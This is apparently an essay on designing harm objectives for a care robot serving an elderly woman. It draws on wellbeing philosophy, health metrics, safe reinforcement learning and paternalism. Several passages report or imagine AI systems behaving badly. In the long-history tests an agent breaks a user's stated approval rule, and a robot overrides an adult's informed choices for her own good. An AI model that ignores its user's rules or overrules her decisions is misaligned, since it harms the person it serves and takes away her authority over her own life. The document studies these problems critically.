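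An objective list contains things that are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them. Friendship and knowledge are common entries, and some philosophers add autonomy. By this standard the woman has lost a great deal, however contented she is. Critics call such lists elitist. One response is a hybrid theory, on which friendship benefits her only if she enjoys or wants it. A person can also accept a list without thinking it permits interference, and consistently believe both that she is worse off in her chair and that nobody may make her get out of it.

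### Whether a life is the sum of its moments

A robot's objective normally adds up a score for each step. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, denies that the value of a life can be calculated this way. He compares two lives that contain the same amount of momentary wellbeing but in opposite orders. One starts in deprivation and rises through struggle to success and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides into disaster and a miserable old age. He expects most people to think the rising life is better. If only the total mattered, a happy childhood would count as a secure gain whatever came later, but nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography and concludes that the subject is "fifteen years to the good".

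The philosopher Michael Slote explained the preference for a life that improves over one that declines by giving more weight to what happens late in life. Velleman thinks the order matters because it affects how events fit together in the person's life story. A politician offered ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, with no other details, would probably be indifferent, but he would care whether the success rewarded a long struggle or came just before a collapse. A lottery win might improve his days as much as an election victory, but it would make his years of campaigning pointless.

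Velleman concludes that no algorithm can compute the value of a life from amounts of momentary wellbeing, even if it accounts for their order and gives some years more weight than others. The same amounts can belong to different stories. The woman might spend a year on tedious exercises and then be able to walk to the neighbours' house. Or she might spend the same tedious year, have the robot take over the stairs anyway, and be just as contented from day to day afterwards. Her momentary wellbeing adds up to the same total in both cases, but in the second her effort was wasted.

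*Atomists* hold that the value of a life depends only on the value of its moments. *A new well-being atomism* defends this position by counting the relations between moments, and the role of narrative, as part of the moments' value. The day she reaches the neighbours' door could then be worth more because of the exercises that led to it. The designer can still add up the values of moments, but the robot needs to know her history to score that day, not just that day's sensor readings. A later book chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, takes the stricter view that narrative matters only when it affects experience, so the wasted year is worse only if she feels that she wasted it.

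In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) asks what best explains the apparent importance of an upward slope, in which a life gets better over time. The answer matters a good deal to an engineer. If the slope itself were valuable, a designer could easily add a term for it to the robot's objective. But that term would also reward the robot for making a person's first year miserable so that the later ones looked like progress.

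### The harm of dying

An objective that only subtracts points for bad days counts an early death as a benefit, because no more bad days follow. Epicureans believe death is not bad for the person who dies, because she never experiences being dead and there seems to be no time at which it harms her.

The usual answer is the deprivation account, whose defenders include Thomas Nagel and Ben Bradley. Solberg and Gamlund (2016), in *The badness of death and priorities in health*, quote Nagel's claim that death is an evil "only because of what it deprives us of". This account uses the comparison from the previous section, with the rest of the life the person would have had as the baseline. Solberg and Gamlund point out that people accept other harms and benefits of this kind. An undetected cancer is bad for a patient who feels well, and a vaccine benefits someone even though there is no moment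 at which she fails to fall ill.

If everyone who escapes an early death lived to 86, an infant who dies would lose 86 years, a 30-year-old 56, and an 80-year-old six, although someone who has already reached 80 can expect perhaps nine more. The simplest version of the account therefore implies that the worst time to die is immediately after coming into existence. Most people think they began to exist before birth. If they are right, a fetus's death would be worse for the fetus than a young adult's death is for the young adult. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, finds that deeply implausible.

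On his alternative, the strength of a person's interest in a future good depends on how large the good is and how closely she is connected to the future self who would receive it. The connections include memories, intentions, and lasting beliefs and character traits, all carried by the same brain. An infant has a lot of life to lose but few connections to the adult who would live it. A 30-year-old has strong connections to her future self and decades to lose. An 80-year-old usually has strong connections too, but to a much shorter future.

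Solberg and Gamlund illustrate the difference with a weight that rises to 1 at about the age of ten. An infant's loss, at a weight of 0.5, is 86 × 0.5 = 43 years, less than the 71 years a 15-year-old loses. At 80 the weight is 1, so the woman's loss is the same as on the simple deprivation account. In *The Badness of Dying Early*, Broome also tries to explain why an infant's death seems less bad than a young adult's, but he finds a problem with each of two interpretations of McMahan's account and offers a different explanation.

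McMahan's own version also applies to adults, because their psychological ties to their future selves normally weaken with time too. At 80, the woman has a stronger interest in being able to walk at 81 than in being able to walk at 90. An objective that counted only her interests at 80 would therefore discount the slow decline, even if the robot could forecast it perfectly. To give the decline its full weight, the designer would also have to count her interests at 90.

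A serious wrong can also cause only a small loss. McMahan's example is a man who will die within a day and spend that day lying in bed. Killing him painlessly takes almost nothing from him, but it fails to respect him as an autonomous person. If a robot's objective penalized killing only for the years lost, the penalty for killing him would be almost zero.

### Counting healthy years

Health economists measure death and disability on one scale. The *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, counts health that a person has, and the *disability-adjusted life year*, or DALY, counts health that she loses. For one person, the basic formulas in Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, come to this:

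$$\text{QALYs}=\sum_i q_i t_i \qquad\qquad \text{DALYs}=L+\sum_i w_i t_i$$

Here tᵢ is the number of years she spends in health state i. The quality weight q is 1 for perfect health and 0 for being dead, and can be negative for states that people consider worse than death. The disability weight w ranges from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a loss equivalent to being dead. L is her remaining life expectancy at the age when she died.

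If a man lives from 60 to 80 with a disability weighted 0.2 and then dies with nine expected years left, he loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 healthy years to the disability and 9 to the death, for a total of 13 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). The number of years lost to a death (L) depends on the life expectancy used as a baseline. In describing the methods of the Global Burden of Disease study, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) gives the example of a 20-year-old man killed in a car accident in South Africa in 2010. His death counts as 66 lost years because that was the remaining life expectancy of 20-year-old women in Japan, the highest in the world.

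A common scale lets the robot's designer weigh a fatal fall now against years of dependence, but it can favour risks that few people would let a machine take with their mother. If the woman has nine years left and dependence has a weight of 0.2, she loses 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 healthy years by staying in the chair. A walking programme with a 19 per cent chance of killing her on the first day would score better if it otherwise kept her fully independent, because the expected loss is only 0.19 × 9 = 1.71 healthy years.

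The result depends on assumptions that Turner and colleagues set out. The standard method assumes that people are risk-neutral about how long they live, so one certain extra year is worth the same as an even chance of two extra years or none. It also gives a health state the same weight however long it lasts, so her ninth year in the chair counts as the same loss as her first. Researchers have tested these assumptions and built alternatives that relax some of them, including one that allows for risk aversion.

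The first Global Burden of Disease study, published in 1993, also discounted future years. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* gives the usual rate as 3 per cent a year, which makes a healthy year gained ten years from now worth 26 per cent less than one gained today. Discounting each loss from the day it begins reduces the man's 20 years of disability from 4 lost years to about 3, and his death from 9 lost years to a little under 8. The disability shrinks by a larger share because it lasts longer. The early studies also applied age weights, under which the value of a year of life rose until the age of 22 and then steadily fell.

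The 2010 edition dropped both adjustments, which IHME attributes to the controversy they had caused and to consultation with philosophers, ethicists and economists. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* gives the more practical reason that the results became easier to calculate and interpret. Solberg and Gamlund list the usual arguments for discounting: the future is uncertain, people care less about distant benefits, and treatments will improve. The first and third are about whether a benefit will arrive or what it will take to produce it. A designer can include both in the forecast, and neither makes a year of good health at 90 less valuable to the person living it.

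### Whose opinion of the chair

The disability weights come from surveys of the public. According to IHME, almost 14,000 people in five countries answered household surveys for the 2010 study, and more than 16,000 answered online. IHME also reports that the rankings were similar across the surveys. But people who have a disability often judge it less severely than those who imagine having it. Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002), in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, attribute much of the gap to adaptation. If outsiders give a condition a weight of 0.2 and the people who live with it give it 0.05, 20 years of it count as a loss of four healthy years under the first weight and one under the second.

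Outsiders may be wrong about life in a wheelchair because they tend to think about the chair and forget the rest of the day. But a patient's rating can also rise because she expects less. Menzel and colleagues therefore separate adaptation into its elements before asking whether it makes patients' ratings a questionable guide to dividing up resources. Stolk and van Nooten (2005), in *In the Literature*, note that patients can reach a high level of wellbeing despite chronic illness because they eventually adapt. A woman in a wheelchair may give the same higher rating whether she has learned to cook from it, which improves her life, or has merely stopped expecting visitors, which does not.

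Neither set of weights is safe to use alone. The patients' weights can make preventing a disability seem barely worthwhile, while the public's count a year of a disabled person's life for less than a year of anyone else's, which matters when the same weights are used to decide whom to treat. *QALYs, Disability Discrimination, and the Role of Adaptation* (Mosquera 2023) proposes a patient-sensitive measure of quality of life in response to such problems. A care robot adds a further difficulty because it affects how the woman adapts. At 80 she has not lived in the chair and may dread it too much, and by 88 she knows what it is like but has formed her opinion under eight years of the robot's care.

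McMahan describes a case of much deeper adaptation. A girl is born with spina bifida, a defect of the spine, because her mother ignored medical advice during pregnancy. Her condition affects what work she does, whom she marries and which children she has. As an adult, she may have no reason to regret it, because without it her life would have lacked most of what she loves. The woman in the chair, however, had her friends and habits before the robot arrived, so at least at first she can compare her present life with one that she remembers and valued.

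### Keeping a life plan within reach

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, judge an AI system by how it affects a person's ability to pursue her own life plan. They build on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which looks at what people are actually able to do and be. In their model, a person's options depend on her resources, her own characteristics, and the society around her. In one of their examples, strong legs allow a person to use a two-storey house as safe shelter. The same house becomes less safe for her as she weakens.

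Let Q be the set of lives open to her before she interacts with the system and Q′ the set open to her afterwards. London and Heidari set two necessary conditions for the interaction to be permissible. The first concerns basic capabilities, for which they use Nussbaum's list of ten, including bodily health, affiliation with other people, play, and control over one's environment. If Q contained at least one life that met a minimum level of every capability, Q′ must contain one too. The second condition protects her own idea of a good life:

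$$\forall b\in M(Q,v)\;\;\exists b'\in Q':\; v(b')\succeq v(b)$$

The function v rates a life separately on each of the person's goals, and M(Q, v) is the set of available lives that no other available life beats. One life beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The condition requires that, for each life in M(Q, v), she still has an option at least as good on every goal. More comfort therefore cannot make up for less friendship if she values both. London and Heidari avoid a single scale because they do not want to assume that everything in a life can be traded for something else. Because v does not give a single score, a designer cannot put it in place of U and subtract a penalty for harm.

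To apply this, a robot would first have to know what the woman wants her life to contain, as distinct from what she asks for on a given afternoon. It would also have to know why she wants it. London and Heidari give the example of cooking, which one older person enjoys as a creative outlet and another does only to remain independent. Carrying her own cup may be part of how the woman wants to live, or merely a way of getting tea. In the second case, she loses nothing she values if the robot carries it for her, unless her strength for other things depends on doing it herself. So the robot would also need a model of how her body responds to years of use and disuse, and enough knowledge of her surroundings to tell whether she could still reach the neighbours and whether they would welcome her. Heitzig and Potham's objective requires less knowledge, because it counts the goals she could reach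 whether or not she values them.

Even with all this information, the conditions could miss her decline. London and Heidari model a person at the time of an interaction, with her characteristics and values fixed, but do not specify how long an interaction lasts. If each cup is a separate interaction, no single cup removes a life from her options. If the whole decade is one interaction, the robot has to separate its own effect on her legs from the effect of age. She might also pass both tests while unable to stand, as long as the robot can take her wherever she wants to go. London and Heidari warn that with this kind of reliance, any fault in the system threatens everything that depends on it.

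They do not intend their model for automated use, and they expect estimates of a person's values to often be wrong. In one of their cases, an adult child installs a monitoring system for a parent because the child values safety most, but the parent cares more about privacy. They would allow someone to override a competent adult only if he knows what she would choose, she is unaware of a fact that would change her mind, there is no way to tell her, and the burden on her is proportionate. There is often no way to tell a friend who is boarding the wrong train, but a robot could hardly ever meet that requirement with the woman, because it has ten years to explain what the chair is doing to her legs.

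## Adding up harm over moments, tasks and years

Once a designer has chosen a baseline and a measure of loss, each day of the woman's life can be scored. The objective then has to combine ten years of scores into one total. Depending on the rule used to combine them, the same scores can amount to serious harm or to none.

### Each step or the whole course

Suppose painful physiotherapy leaves the woman 10 points worse off in the first week than she would have been without it, and 10 points better off in each of the next three weeks. Let ℓₜ be her loss at step t, with a gain written as a negative loss. The four weeks are then 10, −10, −10 and −10, and there are two obvious ways to add them:

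$$H_{\text{step}}=\sum_t \max(0,\ell_t) \qquad\qquad H_{\text{course}}=\max\Big(0,\sum_t \ell_t\Big)$$

The stepwise rule counts every gain as zero before adding, so it gives a harm of 10. The whole-course rule adds first and gives max(0, −20) = 0. If the objective forbids all harm and counts it stepwise, the robot can never help with the therapy, even if she has agreed to the pain. The whole-course rule allows the therapy, but it would also let the robot offset an injury with enough small pleasures.

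A compromise is to add up gains and losses within a fixed period, such as four weeks, and then add up the harm from each period. The result depends on where the periods begin. The harm is 0 if a period starts with the therapy, but 10 if the painful week is the last week of a period, because the gains then fall in the next one.

Many safety rules compare the harm at each step with a threshold and never add it up. Suppose the limit is a loss of 1 point a day for the woman, and the robot's habits cause a loss of 0.5. The robot passes the test every day, but over a year she loses 0.5 × 365 = 182.5 points. Both formulas above would count all 182.5, because neither ignores small losses.

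The total also depends on whether a loss lasts. Suppose the robot's habits cost her 0.01 points of mobility a day. If she recovers every night, the losses over a year add up to 3.65. If she never recovers, she is 0.01 points down on the first day, 0.02 on the second and 3.65 on the last, and the daily shortfalls add up to 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 365), or about 668. If the baseline were reset every morning, the total would be 3.65 in both cases.

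### A penalty for harm at each step

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Jingyi Li, Peng Wu and Chengchun Shi, builds stepwise harm into a learning algorithm. Its baseline at each step is a reference action a′, such as the milder of two treatments. The *harm rate* is the probability that a person in state x does worse under the chosen action a than she would have done under a′:

$$\mathrm{HR}(x;a,a')=\Pr\big(Y_t(a)<Y_t(a')\mid X_t=x\big)$$

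Yₜ(a) is the outcome at step t if the person receives action a. The learner then maximises a penalised reward, in which β sets how much the harm rate matters:

$$R_t(a)=Y_t(a)-\beta\,\mathrm{HR}(X_t;a,a')$$

The algorithm works from records of past decisions. It first estimates the average and spread of outcomes for each action in each state, uses them to calculate the harm rate, and subtracts the penalty from every recorded outcome. It then applies a standard method called fitted Q-iteration to the altered records to estimate the long-term value of each action. This method needs no changes because the penalty is already in the data.

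As with the two treatments earlier, the data cannot show how closely a patient's outcomes under different actions are related, so the first stage has to use an assumed value. Li and colleagues recommend trying several.

They illustrate the trade-off with four patients who each receive surgery or medication at two successive steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 18 + 12 = 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 18 + 11 = 29 and lowers the average harm rate from a half to a quarter, or from four cases to two over the eight patient-steps. The second plan therefore has the higher penalised total when β is above 0.5.

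In a simulation with 1,000 people and 20 steps, a small penalty (β = 0.1) reduced the average harm from 0.126 to 0.070 and lowered the outcome by less than 2 per cent. Larger penalties lowered the outcome much more relative to the harm they prevented. At β = 0.5, harm fell to 0.043 and the outcome dropped from 2.30 to 1.71. Raising β to 0.9 prevented no further harm, and the outcome fell to 0.98, well below the 1.55 from choosing actions at random.

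Li and colleagues also applied the method to HIV treatment, using 60 months of data on 8,916 synthetic patients. Without a penalty, the learned policy had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27 per cent. With the penalty, the harm rate fell to between 6.5 and 13 per cent, depending on β and on the assumption about paired outcomes. Li and colleagues describe the outcome with the penalty as comparable, although it was 6 to 19 per cent lower than without it. The treatments in the original records did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38 per cent.

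The harm term compares only the immediate outcomes of the two actions. If the woman is more comfortable in the moment when the robot fetches her cup than when she walks to get it, fetching it has a harm rate of zero every day. Her later weakness can affect the policy only by lowering future outcomes. The harm term can also block a helpful treatment. In a variant that penalises the size of the loss instead of its probability, the four weeks of physiotherapy score 20 − 10β, so a robot with β above 2 would not start them, even though they leave her better off overall.

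### Seventeen minutes at 0.99

The weight of future outcomes depends on the discount factor, which is 0.9 in these experiments. With monthly steps, an outcome one year away keeps 28 per cent of its weight, and an outcome five years away keeps 0.2 per cent.

A factor of 0.99 discounts later harm less at each step, but a robot that chooses its movements uses far shorter time steps. A harm 1,000 steps away keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of its weight, or about 0.004 per cent. If each step lasts a second, 1,000 steps take about 17 minutes. The robot would then prefer causing a harm of 23,000 points in 17 minutes to causing a harm of 1 point now.

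The same factor has very different effects with longer steps:

| Length of a step | Time until a harm has half its weight | Weight of a harm ten years away |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 69 seconds | Effectively zero |
| One day | 69 days | About 0.00000000000001 per cent |
| One year | 69 years | 90 per cent |

With one-second steps, the discount factor would have to be about 0.9999999978 for a harm ten years away to keep half its weight. Even the 3 per cent annual discount rate that health economists have used is equivalent to a factor of 0.99992 per day.

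Discount factors so close to 1 make learning harder. Li and colleagues prove a limit on how far their learned policy can fall short of the best one, and one term in that limit is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)³. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this term 1,000 times larger. The term is also roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so the same guarantee would take about a million times as many. The guarantee covers the worst case, and a learner may do much better in practice. A designer could split the decisions between two programs, one choosing movements every second and the other choosing each month how much to help.

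### Averages and explicit limits

Another option is to drop the discount factor and limit the average harm per step. The safety constraint then becomes

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\Big]\le d$$

where cₜ is the cost at step t and d is the highest average the designer will accept. According to *ACPO* (2023), which presents an algorithm for such problems, discounted safety costs push a learner towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. Suppose a robot causes no harm for 1,000 seconds and then 1 point of harm every second for ever. With a factor of 0.99, the discounted total is only about 0.004, so the robot would pass almost any cap. Its long-run average is 1 point per second, and an average limit of 0.5 would rule it out.

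Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study an agent that runs continuously without resets. They prove that, with high probability, its total overrun of the limit grows no faster than roughly the square root of the time spent learning. The average overrun therefore shrinks towards zero, although the total may keep rising. That may be acceptable for one of their examples, a radio transmitter that has to save power without delaying messages too much, but if the robot learns in the woman's home, she bears the early mistakes.

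Taken literally, the limit also gives no weight to harm over her whole life, because she will live for a finite number of days and any finite total divided by an ever larger T tends to zero. The designer needs an average over a real period, such as ten years. But a single day with 365 points of harm adds only 0.1 a day to a ten-year average, the same as a minor annoyance worth 0.1 points every day.

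A designer can cover both cases by setting several limits at once, such as 1 point of harm in any day and 50 points in any year. The daily limit rules out the terrible day. The robot that does her 0.5 points of harm a day stays within the daily limit but exceeds the yearly one on day 101.

### The bricklayer's knees

Even an objective that weights every year equally may not produce a policy that protects the later years. Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, simulated a bricklayer's 49-year career, ending at 65. Each year, the policy sets how the worker's time is divided among seven activities and how hard he works. Hard bricklaying brings the most reward and damages his knees the most. The career ends early if bricklaying averages less than 15 per cent of his work over five years.

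PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, produced careers that ended at an average age of 27.8 when trained without discounting. All of them ended because the simulated bricklayer was doing too little bricklaying. When Maass and Janzen let the simulation continue past that point during training and replaced the early ending with a penalty, the average age at which careers ended fell to 24.7.

They then fixed the division of time and let the algorithm choose only the effort. Every career now lasted until 65, but in eight of ten training runs the worker started at maximum effort and slowed down only as his body failed. In those runs, his knees ended with a condition score of 0.52, where 1 is undamaged. A planning method that works backwards from age 65 found a better policy, with low effort from the start and a final score of 0.79.

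Training on longer careers did not close this gap. The final score was 0.52 whether the simulated careers in training lasted 13, 20, 30 or 49 years. Maass and Janzen trace the problem to the start of training. While the knees are undamaged, extra effort brings an immediate benefit and seems to have no downside, so the learner moves to maximum effort within the first 1 per cent of training and usually stays there.

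The comparison favours the planner, because it has direct access to the hidden damage. The learner receives only a signal resembling pain, which carries little information until the damage is substantial. The simulation also makes the knees deteriorate faster once their score falls below 0.6, and the gap disappears without this feature. But a care robot could easily face the same conditions, because the woman's weakness is also hard to notice at first and may worsen faster as she moves less.

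### Budgets that reset

The designer also has to decide what happens to a safety budget when an episode ends. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) describes a strict rule that ends an episode as soon as any type of cost exceeds its budget. The next episode starts with a full budget. If each episode were a day with a budget of 25 points of harm, a care robot that had used up its budget by Monday morning would stop until Tuesday. Over ten years (3,650 days), it could cause 91,250 points of harm without ever exceeding its daily budget.

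*Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) instead sets one budget for all episodes together. Its guarantee holds with high probability, but only if the budget is larger than a bound on the errors the algorithm makes while learning. A very small lifetime allowance for harm is therefore the hardest to guarantee.

The robot also needs to know how much of the budget is left. In *Saute RL* (2022), the remaining budget is part of the state, alongside facts such as the positions of the robot and the objects around it. Leaving aside discounting, the update is simple:

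$$w_{t+1}=w_t-c_t,\qquad w_0=b$$

Here b is the whole budget, cₜ is the latest harm, and wₜ is the budget remaining before that harm. The policy can then choose differently in two situations that differ only in the remaining budget. The robot might carry a hot pan past the woman's chair when most of its budget is left, but wait until she has moved when little is left. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes the remaining budget as a measure of the distance to the unsafe region.

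These methods were designed for budgets within an episode, but the same variable could carry a budget from one day to the next. But a ten-year budget raises new problems. In the earlier method, as Yu and colleagues describe it, the reward becomes minus infinity once the budget is exceeded. If a serious accident in the second year takes the harm over the woman's budget, every later action scores minus infinity, and the robot has no reason to prefer a gentle action to a rough one. A robot that reaches its tenth year with most of its budget unused can also cause a great deal of harm before the objective counts any of it as excessive.

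Yu and colleagues avoid the infinite penalty. Their state variable z starts at zero, rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent stays below it. While z is positive, each further violation reduces the agent's reward by an amount that grows with z, up to a maximum.

There is no penalty while z is below zero, so days with harm below the limit build up credit against later harm. With a limit of 1 point a day, a robot that caused no harm for 300 days could cause 2 points a day for the next 300 without penalty. That makes sense for a transmitter, whose quiet periods make up for busy ones. For the woman, a designer could stop z from falling below zero, so that good days could cancel an existing excess but not offset later harm.

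The budget should also belong to the woman, not the robot. If she gets a new model after five years and its counter starts at zero, the harm from those five years no longer counts. The same problem arises if two robots share the work and each has its own budget.

### Small risks over ten years

Slow losses are one way for harm to add up, and repeated small chances of a serious accident are another. If each hour carries a probability p of a dangerous failure, the chance of at least one failure in n hours is

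$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A robot that works 8 hours a day for ten years works 29,200 hours. If it has an average of one dangerous failure per million hours, the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁹²⁰⁰, or about 2.9 per cent. The woman and anyone else in her home bear all of this risk. To reduce the chance of a dangerous failure to 0.1 per cent, the manufacturer would need a rate of about one in 29 million hours. Not every dangerous failure injures someone, so the chance of an injury would be lower.

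The formula assumes that each hour's risk is the same and independent of the others. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version that needs neither assumption in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. If the chance of a violation at each opportunity is at least ε given any violation-free history, then the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

They also show that a shrinking risk can still make failure certain in the long run. Suppose a robot improves with practice, so its chance of a violation is 1/2 at the first opportunity, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of no violation in n opportunities is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. If the chances fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the robot has an even chance of never committing a violation. Failure is certain in the first case because the chances add up to infinity, whereas in the second their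 sum is finite.

Risk can also rise with time. Shen and colleagues tested software agents on tasks where the user had stated a safety rule earlier, such as asking for approval before deleting any email. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4 per cent of runs when the rule appeared only in a long earlier history, compared with 1 per cent when the history was short or the user repeated the rule. A care robot might similarly lose track of an instruction the daughter gave in its first month.

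Their remedy reduced such violations to zero in the tests with GPT-5.5. It stores each rule separately, adds it to the agent's instructions when a relevant task comes up, and checks proposed actions before they take effect. The check can miss a violation if an earlier part of the system fails to store or retrieve the rule.

### What longer tasks show

Robotics researchers call a task long-horizon when it consists of several dependent steps, such as taking food from a refrigerator, heating it and serving it. In their survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) note that a robot can look competent at each step while an early error builds up into dangerous contact later. They also find a shortage of safety benchmarks for robots that handle objects.

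*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) monitors simulated robots for violations of rules about order and timing. For example, after touching raw food, a robot must not touch clean dishes until it has been through a cleaning step. Across 50 kitchen tasks, the share of runs with at least one violation rose from 12 per cent on single-step tasks to 60 per cent on long ones.

Some increase is inevitable, because a longer task contains more opportunities to break a rule. But the number of violations per opportunity also rose, from about 0.03 to about 0.075. If a task had 12 independent opportunities, a 3 per cent chance of a violation at each would lead to at least one violation in 31 per cent of runs, and a 7.5 per cent chance would raise that to 61 per cent.

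Extending this trend to ten years would be a mistake. The long tasks may also be harder for reasons other than their length, and Huang and colleagues treat the increase as specific to this set of tasks. A second set of simulated tasks, none of them comparably long, showed no such increase.

Their results also show that the counting method changes which danger looks worst. Collisions and other unwanted contacts were the most frequent violations in the kitchen, but per opportunity they were about as risky as unstable releases, which had far fewer chances to occur. Contamination lasted longest, because the violation continues until the robot cleans itself. A designer who counts incidents would work on collisions first, while one who measures time in an unsafe state would start with hygiene.

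In one of their comparisons, three versions of the same robot model, each trained differently, completed between 18 and 55 per cent of tasks, but all committed about 0.05 violations per opportunity. A version that succeeds more often could therefore cause more harm in total if its owner responds by giving it more work.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures time near danger as well as actual violations. Each hazard, such as a hot surface, has a hard boundary and a wider warning zone around it. *Cumulative safety cost* adds up how far the robot goes into the zone at each step, and *risk exposure time* counts the steps it spends there or past the boundary. If cost rises in proportion to depth, one step at depth 10 and ten steps at depth 1 have the same cumulative cost, but the ten steps have ten times the exposure time.

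In one run, a robot lifted a pot and completed its task. It crossed a hard boundary only briefly, but it spent 62 per cent of the run inside at least one warning zone or past a boundary. Across the four models with full results, 6 to 12 per cent of all runs completed the task but violated a safety limit. The strongest model also had the fewest unsafe successes and the lowest safety cost. In the kitchen tasks, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found no clear link between success and safety.

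A similar measure could help with the woman's slow decline if the designer applied it to her condition instead of the robot's movements. The warning zone might begin at the point where she can barely climb the stairs. Each day below that level would add to her exposure time, even if she got no worse that day. But exposure time doesn't measure how far below that level she is, so a day when she struggles with the stairs would count the same as a day when she cannot stand. The objective would therefore need the cumulative cost as well.

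These benchmarks are short compared with a life. The human demonstrations behind the main kitchen models consist of 30,000 examples totaling 482 hours, or about 58 seconds each. Ten years of work at 8 hours a day would contain 1.8 million tasks of that length, while all the demonstrations would fill only 60 such days. Both benchmarks run entirely in simulation and record what the robot does to objects and safety margins, so neither could detect that a person had become weaker.

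## Present discomfort, later harm and the person's own choices

Even if the care robot could forecast the woman's decline accurately, and its objective gave every later year full weight, the designer would still have to decide what the robot may do today, against her wishes, for the sake of those years. It could nag her to do exercises that hurt, refuse to pour her a third drink, or leave her cup in the kitchen so that she has to walk there and keeps her strength.

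Nagging leaves the decision to her, because she can ignore it. Refusing her the drink also leaves it to her in the first year, when she can get up and pour one herself. After eight years in the chair she can't, and the same refusal amounts to a ban. If the robot leaves the cup in the kitchen, she only has to walk a short way at 80, but at 88 she goes thirsty, even though doing nothing seems the mildest option. A robot can reduce this harm with graded help, as occupational therapists do. It might encourage her first, then offer an arm, and bring the cup only if she still can't manage.

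### How a long horizon favours interference

Suppose a third drink gives a woman 5 points of enjoyment tonight and lowers her health by 0.01 points on every later day. A robot that looks one day ahead pours it. The total harm passes 5 points after 500 days and reaches 36.5 over ten years, so a robot with a ten-year horizon refuses. The same calculation rules out late nights, butter and afternoons reading in bed, because almost any habit has a small predicted harm that adds up over a long horizon. Discounting would shrink the total, but it would also shrink the harm counted for her lost strength. If she reaches 89 with a year left to live, the drink's total harm is only 3.65 points, so the robot pours it.

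An objective with a long horizon should also count the lasting benefits of a habit, such as the company a woman gets when her neighbour comes round for a drink every Friday. Medical data can support a forecast of what alcohol does to the woman's health, but there is no comparable data on what those Fridays are worth to her. Irritation from the robot's interference also adds up. Ten prompts a day for ten years is 36,500 prompts, which at 0.1 points of irritation each comes to 3,650 points.

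Errors grow at the same rate. If the true effect of the drink lies between a gain of 0.01 points a day and a loss of 0.03, the ten-year total lies between a gain of 36.5 and a loss of 109.5. A designer could let the robot interfere only when even the most favourable forecast is a loss greater than tonight's enjoyment. The robot would then pour the drink, but it could still stop her from stepping onto a broken stair.

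### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for her own good. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, asks what could justify a caring machine in refusing a request. A machine that infers people's goals from their behaviour would infer that a compulsive gambler wants to gamble, and would help him do it. Christian considers possible grounds for refusal, including the carer's values, the goals of the person's future self, her "higher" purposes where her goals conflict, and an objective idea of her wellbeing. Much of his discussion concerns parents and children, but the woman is an adult who has been in charge of her own evenings for sixty years.

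*Soft paternalism* permits interference only when a choice is not fully the person's own, because she is misinformed, confused or acting under a compulsion. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. Soft paternalism is attractive mainly because it serves the person's own aims. It allows a robot to refuse to pour a person a third drink if she has forgotten that she took a sedative. If she remembers, understands the risk and still wants the drink, the robot pours it.

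A robot looking for a defect in her choice will nearly always find one. Few people judge ten-year risks accurately, and by the third drink the first two have affected her judgement. A designer could guard against this by requiring the robot to name a specific mistake and try to correct it before overriding her. This requirement is close to London and Heidari's condition that there must be no way to tell the person what she doesn't know.

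*Hard paternalism* permits interference even with an informed and voluntary choice. The case for it is strongest when the loss is serious and permanent and the interference is minor, as with laws that require seat belts. If the woman loses the ability to walk, she also loses many of the choices she might want to make at 88. Making her fetch her own cup may therefore protect more freedom than it takes away.

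However, other people are poorly placed to judge what a drink or an afternoon's rest is worth in someone's life. Overruling an adult on such matters also takes away her authority over her own life. Unlike a seat-belt law, which imposes one requirement on everyone, a robot could overrule one woman in her own home many times a day. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a review, quotes Sharkey and Sharkey's warning that restraining people to keep them from harm could lead to "authoritarian robotics".

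### Consent given in advance

The woman could settle the matter herself by telling the robot at breakfast never to pour her more than two drinks, whatever she says in the evening. Ulysses did something similar when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. The best argument for obeying such an instruction is that the robot would be enforcing her judgement and not its own.

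The objection to advance consent is that it gives the earlier self power over a later self who may know more. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with such a case. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. She may just be hungry, in which case this is the kind of request she wanted it to refuse, but she may instead have learned that she has six months to live, which would be a good reason to change her mind.

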